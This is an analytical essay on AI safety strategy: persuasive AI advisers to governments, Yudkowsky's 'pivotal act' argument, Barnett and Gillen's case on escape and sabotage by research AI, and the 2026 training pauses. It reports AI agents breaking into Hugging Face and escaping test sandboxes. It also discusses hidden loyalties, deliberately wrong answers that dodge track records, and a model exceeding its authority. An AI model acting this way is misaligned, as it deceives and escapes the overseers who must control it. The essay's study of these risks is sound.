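An AI adviser seems to have little autonomy because it only produces text and can't sign a treaty or order a company to stop training. But its advice takes effect through the minister it advises, who is also supposed to reject bad advice, so she becomes a weaker safeguard as the adviser becomes more persuasive.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI can still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so these promises do not establish how independent the decisions will be.

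A small calculation shows why better advice may not make the minister safer. If a share *e* of the recommendations is bad and she rejects bad ones with probability *r*, the share of recommendations that are bad and that she follows is

*e*(1 − *r*).

Suppose 10% of an AI adviser's recommendations to an official are bad and she rejects 60% of those, so she follows bad advice 4% of the time. If a new adviser gives bad recommendations only 5% of the time but is so convincing that she rejects just 20% of them, she still follows bad advice 4% of the time. A misaligned adviser could leave her much worse off, because it could save its bad advice for the decision that matters most.

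The best evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. One group of persuaders was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

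AI was also better than professional canvassers at changing what people did. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Unlike a paid participant in an online study, a minister has expert staff and hears from people who disagree, and she may have held her view for years. But AI's advantage over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, so it would be unwise to assume that a minister's position protects her from being persuaded by AI.

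### Checking facts and limiting contact

Requiring the adviser to cite facts helps only if somebody checks them. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seem to have won largely by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. People could hardly tell when the claims were false, because the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. If an official needs ten minutes to check a claim, checking 37 would take more than six hours.

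Limiting the length of AI's messages would therefore make its advice both easier to check and less persuasive. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation, which an official could check in two hours. It was still very persuasive, but no more so than the coached debaters.

Limits on repeated private contact with an AI adviser also make sense. When the researchers surveyed many participants again five to ten months later, the effect of one conversation with AI had fallen from about 13 points to 2. If a minister talked to the same adviser every week, the effect would not have time to fade. She and several officials could instead receive a written briefing from a model that keeps no memory of their earlier exchanges. The government should keep every version of the briefing so that others can see whether the advice changed after she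 objected to it.

Human experts are most useful if they write down their own view before they read the AI's. Otherwise they may adopt the AI's mistakes, as the raters in Shi and colleagues' study may have done. Following this rule takes time, and it may be the first rule people drop in a crisis.

### Rival advisers and track records

The minister could also have two advisers argue opposite sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defending opposite answers, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. When groups voted after a debate, with some votes counting for more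 than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. A single adviser reduced accuracy most among people who shared the scientific consensus. When it argued against their beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

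These are good reasons to prefer two opposed advisers to one, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Each debate also had a true side, whereas "we should back the pause" is partly a choice between values. The method suits the factual claims behind the decision, such as whether a company could resume training within a week of a pause ending. The minister should not hand the judging to a weaker AI. Debate made some AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments more accurate, but it did not help in most settings and sometimes reduced accuracy.

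The two advisers should ideally come from different developers. If they disagree, the minister knows she has something to investigate. Agreement is less informative, since even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

A track record is good evidence of how well an AI makes short-range forecasts, and an AI can build one quickly by answering hundreds of questions a season. It is weaker protection against deliberately slanted advice. Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 questions, only five of which concern AI regulation. If it got all five wrong on purpose, its overall accuracy would fall by no more than half a percentage point. The government could score answers on AI policy separately, but it would have few results to judge by, and a new version of the model would have no record of its own.

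### Whose interests the adviser serves

An AI company that supplies the minister's adviser has a direct interest in her decision. A pause could cost the company revenue or, if the company is ahead, stop its rivals from catching up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers could do this openly, in a published policy, or through training that outsiders cannot see.

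An adviser might also have a hidden loyalty to its developer, a foreign state or a political faction. The AI would not need to have developed aims of its own. Someone could have deliberately trained the loyalty into it, or a member of the minister's staff could have added it to the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

Officials can look for such loyalties by describing the same pause twice, once so that it hurts the adviser's developer and once so that it hurts a competitor, and comparing the recommendations. Jensen and colleagues used a similar method, changing the country that eight models advised. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States.

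But the answers could differ without any bias, because the two states have different forces and doctrines. They could also match even if the model isn't loyal to the minister, since a capable model might detect the test or show its preference only in rare circumstances. Using advisers from competing companies would partly help, because their developers' interests would differ on most subjects, but all the developers might want to avoid a pause in AI development.

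Running the model on government computers would prevent the developer from reading the minister's questions or changing the model without her knowledge, but it would not remove a preference the model had already acquired in training. For a decision about regulating AI companies, the government therefore has an especially strong reason to rely on people and institutions that those companies do not pay.

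### Whether advice could be decisive

Good advice could matter a great deal when governments want an agreement but do not trust one another to keep it. Suppose each of two governments values a joint pause at 10, continuing to race at 4 whatever the other does, and pausing alone at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other government will keep to the pause. Pausing is then worth 10*p* on average, so a government gains by it only if

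10*p* > 4, or *p* > 0.4.

If both governments put *p* at 0.3, they will keep racing even though each would prefer the joint pause. Evidence that raised both estimates to 0.5 would change their decisions.

AI could help produce such evidence. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten, while an AI system can answer immediately. Small countries without large foreign ministries would benefit most. Two rival governments could agree on a set of questions and sources, each run its own models on them, and discuss only the answers that differed. AI could also search thousands of combinations of terms for ones that both sides might accept, such as a shorter pause with stricter inspections. Diplomats can judge a proposed compromise on its merits, whether a person or an AI suggested it.

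The same calculation shows how much harm a mistake could do. If the true probability of compliance is 0.1, a government that believes it is 0.5 will pause and can expect a result worth 1 instead of 4. Better advice also cannot produce an agreement if one government prefers racing to a pause that everyone keeps. Trump's promise in November to oppose "globalist regulation" suggests that unwillingness to agree is a large part of the problem at present.

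A persuasive AI might change what governments want, which could be decisive. But people would be relying on a possibly misaligned system to change the minds of its supervisors, so this use falls outside what humans can control unless they have some other strong reason to trust the system.

More modest help would probably not be decisive alone, but it could be enough to secure a deal when governments were already close to agreement, and it does not require a persuasive AI. Officials can use current models to produce sourced facts, short-range forecasts, draft clauses and possible compromises in writing, and check them before the minister sees them. Experts can treat the models' analysis of new policies and bargaining advice as suggestions to challenge. The recommendation itself should come from people, because it may never become clear whether it was right.

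## The argument that every decisive task needs uncontrollable AI

The safest kinds of AI advice to governments are also the least powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar claim in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) about every use of AI that could prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, any AI able to do a decisive task is too capable for people to control.

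### The missing "pivotal weak act"

Yudkowsky claims that no "pivotal weak act" exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions:

- The AI that does it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims.
- The act is strong enough to stop any other AI project from destroying the world a year later.
- People cannot already do it without the AI.

The first condition is easy to meet on its own. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, who opposes planning for pivotal acts, quotes Yudkowsky's claim and agrees with it.

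Yudkowsky would accept an AI that did a decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Even by this low standard, he thinks any AI powerful enough for such a task would be too dangerous. He thinks people would work out how to build a safe and powerful AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone, and he thinks rivals will leave little time to prepare.

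The claim depends on several premises. One of the stronger ones is that a developer cannot protect the world just by being careful. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. His numbers are guesses, but the general point is hard to dispute. Anthropic expected many companies to match Claude Mythos Preview soon after it announced the model.

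He also assumes that if people cannot stop these rivals now, an AI could do so only by working out something people could not. This overlooks tasks that people understand but lack the labour to do. Proving 100 million lines of code correct, for example, would take about 230,000 person-years at the pace developers achieved with the seL4 kernel. An AI that did this work cheaply could make such a project possible without using any ideas that people couldn't understand.

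Yudkowsky argues that if the AI does rely on knowledge that people lack, they cannot check its plan. He compares them to people in the 13th century looking at the design of an air conditioner, who could read every detail and still not see why the air comes out cold. This argument is convincing for plans that act on the whole world, but people can check some things they could not produce themselves. For example, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have found. However, a proof about a program does not stop a rival from training a dangerous model.

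Another premise is that the skills that make an AI useful for these tasks also make it dangerous. Yudkowsky's analogy is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Similarly, an AI that could outmanoeuvre rival companies could probably outmanoeuvre its overseers. But some superhuman skills are narrow. Chess programs beat every human player without threatening them, because the designers could specify every legal move and give the program no other actions. Nobody could write a complete list of allowed actions for an AI meant to stop AI development in the real world.

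Finally, Yudkowsky points out that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and nobody has named one. This is some evidence, though not proof, that none exists, and it puts the burden on anyone who disagrees to give an example. Replying that AI improves gradually is not enough, because a model's hacking could become dangerous before its research became useful.

### Tasks that would be strong enough

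Three tasks come up repeatedly as candidates for an act that would be strong enough.

| Task | Knowledge it needs | Planning it needs | Autonomy it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule | Chemistry and engineering that nobody has yet | Many designs and experiments, each depending on earlier ones | Control of laboratory work, and later of machines too small and numerous to watch |
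| Whole brain emulation, meaning a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer | Which details of a brain matter for thought and character | A long programme of scanning, computing and neuroscience | Control of experiments, and later freedom for the emulations to act |
| Forcibly disabling rivals' AI hardware | Where the hardware is and how its owners protect it | A campaign against opponents who adapt | Fast action in many countries |

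Nanotechnology this powerful may not be physically possible. Proponents of brain emulation hope that the copied people would keep human feelings such as compassion and could do alignment research much faster than anyone alive. But emulations built by an untrusted AI would be untrusted too. People could talk to an emulation at length and still miss a small change in its values, just as alignment tests can miss a hidden aim in an AI.

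Yudkowsky's usual example of disabling rivals is "burn all GPUs". He does not advocate it, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need. If the act destroyed 99% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, about 200,000 would survive, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half if gathered in one place. The AI would therefore have to find nearly every chip and also prevent factories from making more.

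A short human review could not establish that any of these projects was safe. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (January 2024), Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI assistant that does four hours of research almost instantly and then reports to a person. If the AI does *h* hours' worth of human work at a time and the person takes *r* hours to review it and set the next task, research goes faster by a factor of

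*h* / *r*.

A 30-fold speed-up in research would leave the person only eight minutes for each four-hour piece of work. If the person took an hour, the speed-up would be only fourfold.

Breaking the work into short pieces limits the AI less than it seems to. If the AI remembers earlier pieces, it can pursue a plan across many of them, and reviewers who see eight minutes' worth of each may never recognise the plan. If it forgets everything after each piece, it will spend the next four hours catching up.

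### Barnett and Gillen's argument in four steps

Barnett and Gillen discuss AI that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, and they expect useful alignment research to be similarly hard. They argue that such an AI would be dangerous even if nobody asked it to carry out a pivotal act.

They first observe that people can define such a project only by its outcome. A baker can follow a recipe step by step, but nobody can write one for curing cancer. People already assign work to research agents by outcome. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise and let them choose the method. But the researchers had first divided alignment into ten failures, each with its own tests. Where people can divide a project like this, an AI may only ever need to pursue small outcomes. Dividing it well may be the hardest part, though, and people would have to do that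 themselves.

The second step is that reaching the outcome requires overcoming unforeseen obstacles. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to approximate difficult calculations. An AI can't store a solution to every possible obstacle, so it has to find new solutions and learn new skills as it works. Current agents do this better in engineering than in research. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired faulty computing environments but handled setbacks in the research itself badly. Current agents are not yet the kind of AI Barnett and Gillen have in mind, so their good behaviour would be only weak evidence of how their successors would behave.

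From this, Barnett and Gillen infer that the AI will be well described as pursuing a goal. They define a goal that is purely about outcomes with a simple test. Let *A* be the AI's actions, *S* the later state of the world, and *G* whether the AI achieved its goal. Then

P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*).

Success at some aims depends only on how things turn out, not on what the AI did to get there. "Cure this patient" is an example, whereas "never lie" is about the actions themselves. An AI can have both kinds of aim, but Barnett and Gillen expect one that is good at overcoming obstacles to also find ways around its rules. For example, it could obey a ban on false statements and still mislead people with true ones.

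The Hugging Face break-in supports this step, since the agents overcame barriers in pursuit of an assigned goal. But agents are not always so persistent. Those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues stopped long before using up their budget.

The last step is that current training does not determine which goal the AI will have. Developers reward or correct what a model does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose they train an AI to make money, catch it stealing from bank accounts, and penalise it. It might learn to make money honestly, or to make money while avoiding anything that resembles the thefts they caught. Nobody could tell which it had learned until the AI thought of a new kind of theft.

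The conflicting test results for GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern but do not prove it. The model stayed within its authority in OpenAI's test but not in many of the UK AI Security Institute's runs. However, the training methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment also improved behaviour on a hidden benchmark, so the effects of training can extend beyond the test itself. Neither result shows what a model would do over years of research that people could not follow.

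Barnett and Gillen conclude that escaping might not be much harder for a misaligned AI of this kind than doing the science people wanted from it, and that sabotaging or delaying the work might be much easier. A laboratory would then have to choose between supervision loose enough to be dangerous and supervision so strict that research was hardly any faster. Barnett and Gillen are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but they think their report probably contains mistakes that could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically. If each of the four steps had an 85% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the chance that all four were right would be about 52%, which would still be a very good reason for caution.

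They also accepted that some useful AI can be safe, such as AI that writes fairly simple code, but they did not think such an AI could dramatically speed up research. By 2026, agents could design a processor or develop methods for reducing known alignment failures while people kept them confined. Safe AI has therefore turned out to be useful for more than the example suggests, though still not for open-ended research.

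### Small steps and many copies

One reply to Yudkowsky is that many small changes can add up to a decisive one. If ten measures each cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 20% and their effects multiply, about 11% of the original risk remains (0.8¹⁰), though none of the ten would count as a pivotal act. But if half the original risk comes from a developer that none of the measures affect, the ten together reduce the total only to about 55%, and adding more like them can't bring it below half. Yudkowsky's requirement that a pivotal act stop every other project amounts to a requirement that it deal with that developer.

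People might not have to stop every dangerous project if they could withstand the harm from one. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggests that a safe AI in the lead could help with vaccines, deterrence and agreements between rivals. The commenter later accepts that attack is often easier than defence and that a careful project might fall behind less careful ones. Defence therefore helps most if it is in place before the most dangerous models exist.

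Another reply is that thousands of copies of a moderately capable AI could do what no single copy can. This is true of work that people can divide, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws. It is less true of research in which each discovery determines what to try next. If people must do a share *s* of a project at their usual speed, any number of copies can speed it up by a factor of at most

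1 / *s*.

If people do 10% of the work, AI can speed it up at most tenfold. A 30-fold speed-up would require AI to do about 97% of the work, which leaves people very little chance to supervise.

Having many copies also makes the AI more dangerous, as the joint attack on Hugging Face showed. A developer should therefore judge whether it can control the whole group, not just one copy, including when copies work together without permission.

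### Critch's case against acting alone

Critch objects to the plan that a pivotal act implies, in which a team shuts down its rivals. The team might hack into their computers, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, turn the public against them with a media campaign, or threaten them.

He objects partly because of what such a plan would do to the team long before it had an AGI. The team would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with the team, and its members might come to distrust one another as it grew. If they built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves, and it would be hard to stop them from doing something rash. The plan would probably leak as people changed jobs.

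Critch also thinks the reasoning behind the plan is faulty. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it, but he doesn't think this means the first team to build a safe AGI must stop the others itself. Well before then, he argues, the company could show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could help to regulate everyone. He favours developing ways to disable computers in an emergency, but does not want AI companies to plan this.

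The argument is weakest on whether outsiders would act. One commenter on the essay asks what use it is to call something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to do it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that there is a good chance the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk. Events in 2026 partly tested this. After AI agents broke into real companies, the United States and China began to discuss AI incidents but did not agree to inspect each other's data centres.

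Yudkowsky has a different complaint about Critch's proposed "immune system" against rogue AI, which would include devices for disabling computers. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asks who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" because it is frightening, and he thinks Critch's version sounds milder mainly because it is vague. This is a fair criticism of the example, but a treaty that states accept voluntarily is still different from an attack by one company, even if both end with someone switching off a data centre.

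### Having people carry out the plan

People could also ask an AI for a plan and carry it out themselves. The AI would not need control of laboratories or weapons, and people could stop between steps. They would notice some mistakes before these became serious, and the AI could not act faster than they did.

If people ask an AI for a plan to stop every rival AI project, many of the plans that would work might also harm everyone else, and the harm might not be visible in any single step. People who follow instructions they do not understand are carrying out the AI's plan without controlling it. Barnett and Gillen describe a similar problem in research, where a person who approves whatever the AI chooses to learn next does not really control its learning.

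This division of labour works much better if people can test the result on a small scale. Yudkowsky's 13th-century readers could build one air conditioner and feel the cold air, even if they never understood it. People can likewise attack a prototype chip or install a patch on a few machines first. But they can't test a plan to disable all rival hardware on just a few rivals, because the others would notice.

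### The claim applied to the four tasks

| Task | Can people control the AI that does it? | Would it stop others from building dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability patching | Yes, if the AI is confined and people review and install the fixes | No |
| Compute monitoring | Yes, for designing small devices and software that people can verify | Possibly, if states adopt it and enforce limits |
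| Alignment research with measurable targets | Yes, for experiments on small models | No |
| Alignment research that depends on judgement | Not reliably, if people act on conclusions they cannot check | Not unless other developers use the results |
| Sourced advice to governments | Yes, with written and checked briefings | No, though it could help secure an agreement |
| Persuading governments to change their aims | No | Possibly |

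Yudkowsky's claim holds for patching, measurable alignment research and sourced advice, which all meet the safety condition but not the strength condition. Patching could make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape, but a reckless developer could still train one. Even a complete solution to alignment would not be enough by his standard, because a careless company might not use it.

Compute monitoring is the closest to a counterexample. It is the only one of the four tasks that directly limits what other developers can build, and people can supervise much of the design work. It has more trouble meeting Yudkowsky's third condition, because governments could start much of the monitoring now with inspectors, cameras and little help from AI. Failing that condition means only that political agreement is a larger obstacle than a lack of capable AI.

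A commenter on Critch's first essay describes this as a trade-off in which a plan with less technical power needs more political power. AI can reduce the political support that monitoring requires, for example by helping to design a device that does not expose a country's secrets, but it cannot eliminate the need for that support. The most defensible version of Yudkowsky's claim is therefore that no AI that people can control could stop every other developer against their will. This leaves open the possibility that such an AI could help governments that already want to stop those developers.

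Even willing governments might not meet his standard for long, because as training methods improve, someone may be able to build a dangerous model at a site too small for monitors to find.

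## How long the tasks take and how long the range lasts

A decisive task can be within the controllable range and still be finished too late. If governments agreed tomorrow to fit every leading AI chip with a sealed monitoring device, controllable AI systems could help design it, but engineers might still need nearly two years to design and test it. By then, a developer might be able to train a dangerous model on far fewer chips.

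### How fast the models improve

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months, which means they grow 8-fold in a year and 64-fold in two. If the best model now has a horizon of 16 hours, the best model in a year would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about three weeks, and the best model in two years would have the same chance on a task that takes about six months.

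METR has published both faster and slower estimates. In January 2026 it put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. It later lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 300-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
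| 246 to 387 days, without written reasoning | 2- to 3-fold | 4- to 8-fold |

The bottom row comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which measured tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The doubling time varied by subject, and the estimates for single subjects are noisy.

Extending any of these trends for two years is risky. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that a time horizon measures skill at software tasks and depends on the set of tasks used. Rapid progress on those tasks does not mean that models are improving equally fast at persuasion or research judgement.

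Progress could also speed up as AI does more of the research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. If acceleration cut the doubling time from four months to two, horizons would grow 64-fold in a year.

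There may be a limit to such acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that each generation of AI probably needs some minimum time to build, however much of the work AI does. If a generation takes time *T* and multiplies capability by *g*, the doubling time is

*T* / log₂ *g*.

If each generation took the minimum of one month and improved capability 1.5-fold, capability would still double every seven or eight weeks. Such a limit would rule out infinitely fast growth but would still allow growth much faster than today's.

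### Time until a task protects anyone

A task reduces risk only once people have adopted the result. The table assumes that horizons double every four months.

| Task | Time until it has an effect | Growth in horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one serious flaw | About three months for a typical organisation to install the fix | 1.7-fold |
| Rewrite 100 million lines of code in Rust | Three to four years with 50 human reviewers | 500- to 4,000-fold |
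| Reduce a measurable alignment failure | Two days of research, then the next model's training | Small, if that training is soon |
| Add sealed monitoring devices to existing chips | Up to two years, plus installation | Up to 64-fold before installation |
| Replace chips with ones that meter themselves | Five and a half to eight years | Too far ahead to extrapolate |
| Help governments reach an agreement | Hours for a briefing, perhaps years for a treaty | Depends on politics |

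Most of the long delays come from human review, factories and negotiations, so a better model would shorten them only slightly. Waiting for one before starting on patching or monitoring therefore makes little sense. There is more reason to wait with open-ended alignment research, because current models cannot yet do it well.

A simple formula shows how long people have. Suppose existing safeguards would work on models with up to *W* times the present time horizon. If horizons double every *d* months, models will reach that ceiling in

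*d* log₂ *W* months.

If *W* is 8 and *d* is 4, people have 12 months. A task that takes 18 months would be too late unless stronger safeguards raised the ceiling 2.8-fold or slower development lengthened the doubling time to six months. The time horizon is only a rough stand-in for dangerous capability, but the formula shows why slowing development is so valuable. In this example, doubling the strength of the safeguards adds only four months, while doubling the doubling time extends the time available from 12 months to 24.

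### Keeping the same model while rivals advance

For a decisive task, a developer can keep using an older model that it knows how to control, even after it has built a newer one. This also gives people more time to learn the older model's weaknesses.

The models that researchers experiment on can be weaker still. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* compares the computing an experiment uses with the computing an AI researcher uses to plan it. Suppose an experiment runs a large model a million times, and planning it takes a thousand runs. Using ten times as much computing on planning would be worthwhile if it led to an equally informative experiment on a model that needs a hundredth as much computing per run, because the total would fall from about a million runs to the equivalent of 20,000. Some experiments can't be scaled down this far, but much safety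 research might never need the most capable models.

Keeping the working model fixed does not stop rivals from advancing, however. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

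The two estimates measure different gaps, but both imply that a developer acting alone has only months. If it stops at a model it can control, others will probably have an equally capable one within a year, possibly without the safeguards. The developer can still use that time to finish a patch or an experiment, but it cannot stop everyone else from building more capable models.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

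Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some late-stage training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August | Both |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both, with internet access blocked during training |
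| Anthropic, from November | The initial training of its next leading model | At least six weeks | Nothing yet; training should begin in January |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the summer pause to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety.

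The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped test environments and reached the internet, as OpenAI acknowledges in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws the agents used and resumed training on 1 October.

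The exercise also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but had not released a new version. They have since released one. Eleven days was therefore enough to make useful progress on security, though METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to weaknesses the two groups found in a separate review.

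Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Amodei attributed it to a higher standard of safety rather than a particular incident, and said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, but this restriction doesn't apply to safety research.

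Six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling time. If everyone waited that long and all progress stopped in the meantime, time horizons at any later date would be about 21% shorter than without the wait. The real effect is smaller because other companies continue and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models.

Outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company had also told investors in October that it had delayed such a training run for more than a month. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Compute monitoring could help here, because an inspector with access to the company's training records could confirm that the run had not begun.

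### Calls for an extra year or two

The delay is much shorter than the one Amodei proposed in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down could give people an extra year or two to make AI safe. If horizons double every four months, a one-year delay would mean that when AI systems reached a given horizon, they would otherwise have reached one 8 times as long. For a two-year delay, it would be 64 times as long.

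Amodei had thought the 2023 public call for a pause was premature. He compared studying the alignment of models from that time to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He instead proposes laws that would require testing, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how quickly AI can contribute to building its successors. He argues, in part, that careful developers can make AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

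Several rival companies supported his September call, but each has a reason to wait for the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem in July. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would address it by having every developer pause related work when any developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. No such agreement required OpenAI's rivals to stop when OpenAI paused.

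Governments could impose such a rule. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His government sees AI mainly as a competition with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress is divided and that major safety legislation looks unlikely before a serious incident.

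Trump repeated his opposition in November but also said that people must manage AI's "bad elements" very carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could strengthen safeguards, but none of the announced commitments limits the pace of development.

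### Which tasks should come first

Patching should start first because it needs no treaty and each installed fix helps immediately. It makes rogue action harder by leaving a misaligned AI fewer ways to escape or take over other computers. AI companies' own servers are the best place to begin, since better security there also lets humans keep control of more capable AI systems when using them for every other task.

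Monitoring should come next because it lets developers and governments check that others are holding back. Restraint then gives people time for alignment research, especially research that depends on judgement and so cannot go much faster than people can think. The tasks can overlap. Agents can work on measurable alignment failures now, and AI can help officials draft an agreement before anyone has built a new monitoring device.

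Monitoring hardware takes years to build, and people may have those years only if developers slow down. But rivals may refuse to slow down until the hardware can show that everyone is complying.

Crude inspection with chip counts, cameras and power meters can begin before the new hardware exists. Inspectors could verify a complete halt more easily than a limit on training, because a data centre that draws almost no power cannot be training a large model. But a halt would cost the owner much more, so governments might begin with the largest sites.

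Crude inspection could allow time to develop something better. If it supported an agreement that lengthened the doubling time of horizons from four months to eight, they would grow 8-fold during a two-year hardware programme instead of 64-fold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a government running an AI project develop verification technology alongside it, so that leaders can still choose an international agreement if the project proves too dangerous. This answers the technical part of the circularity, but it doesn't help if a government refuses to admit inspectors, and small hidden sites would remain a problem.

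### The danger of braking late

Carlsmith sees a case for saving restraint until AI can help greatly with safety but cannot yet take over. If people can hold back for only a limited time, a pause at that stage is more useful than an earlier one because AI can do much of the safety work during it.

But he is not sure that the amount of restraint available is fixed. An early pause could make later ones easier by giving governments practice at working together and a reason to build the necessary institutions. He also thinks people should be sceptical of any plan to race to the brink of disaster and stop at the last moment. The developers might not stop in time, and the race would have created momentum that was hard to halt. By then the models could also speed up AI development rapidly if anyone used them for it.

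Slow institutions make this worse. Even the narrow Chip Security Act was still not law nine months after a House committee approved it. At a four-month doubling time, horizons grow nearly fivefold in nine months. If an agreement to slow down took that long, governments would have to start work on it when the best models' horizons were about a fifth of the longest that safeguards could handle.
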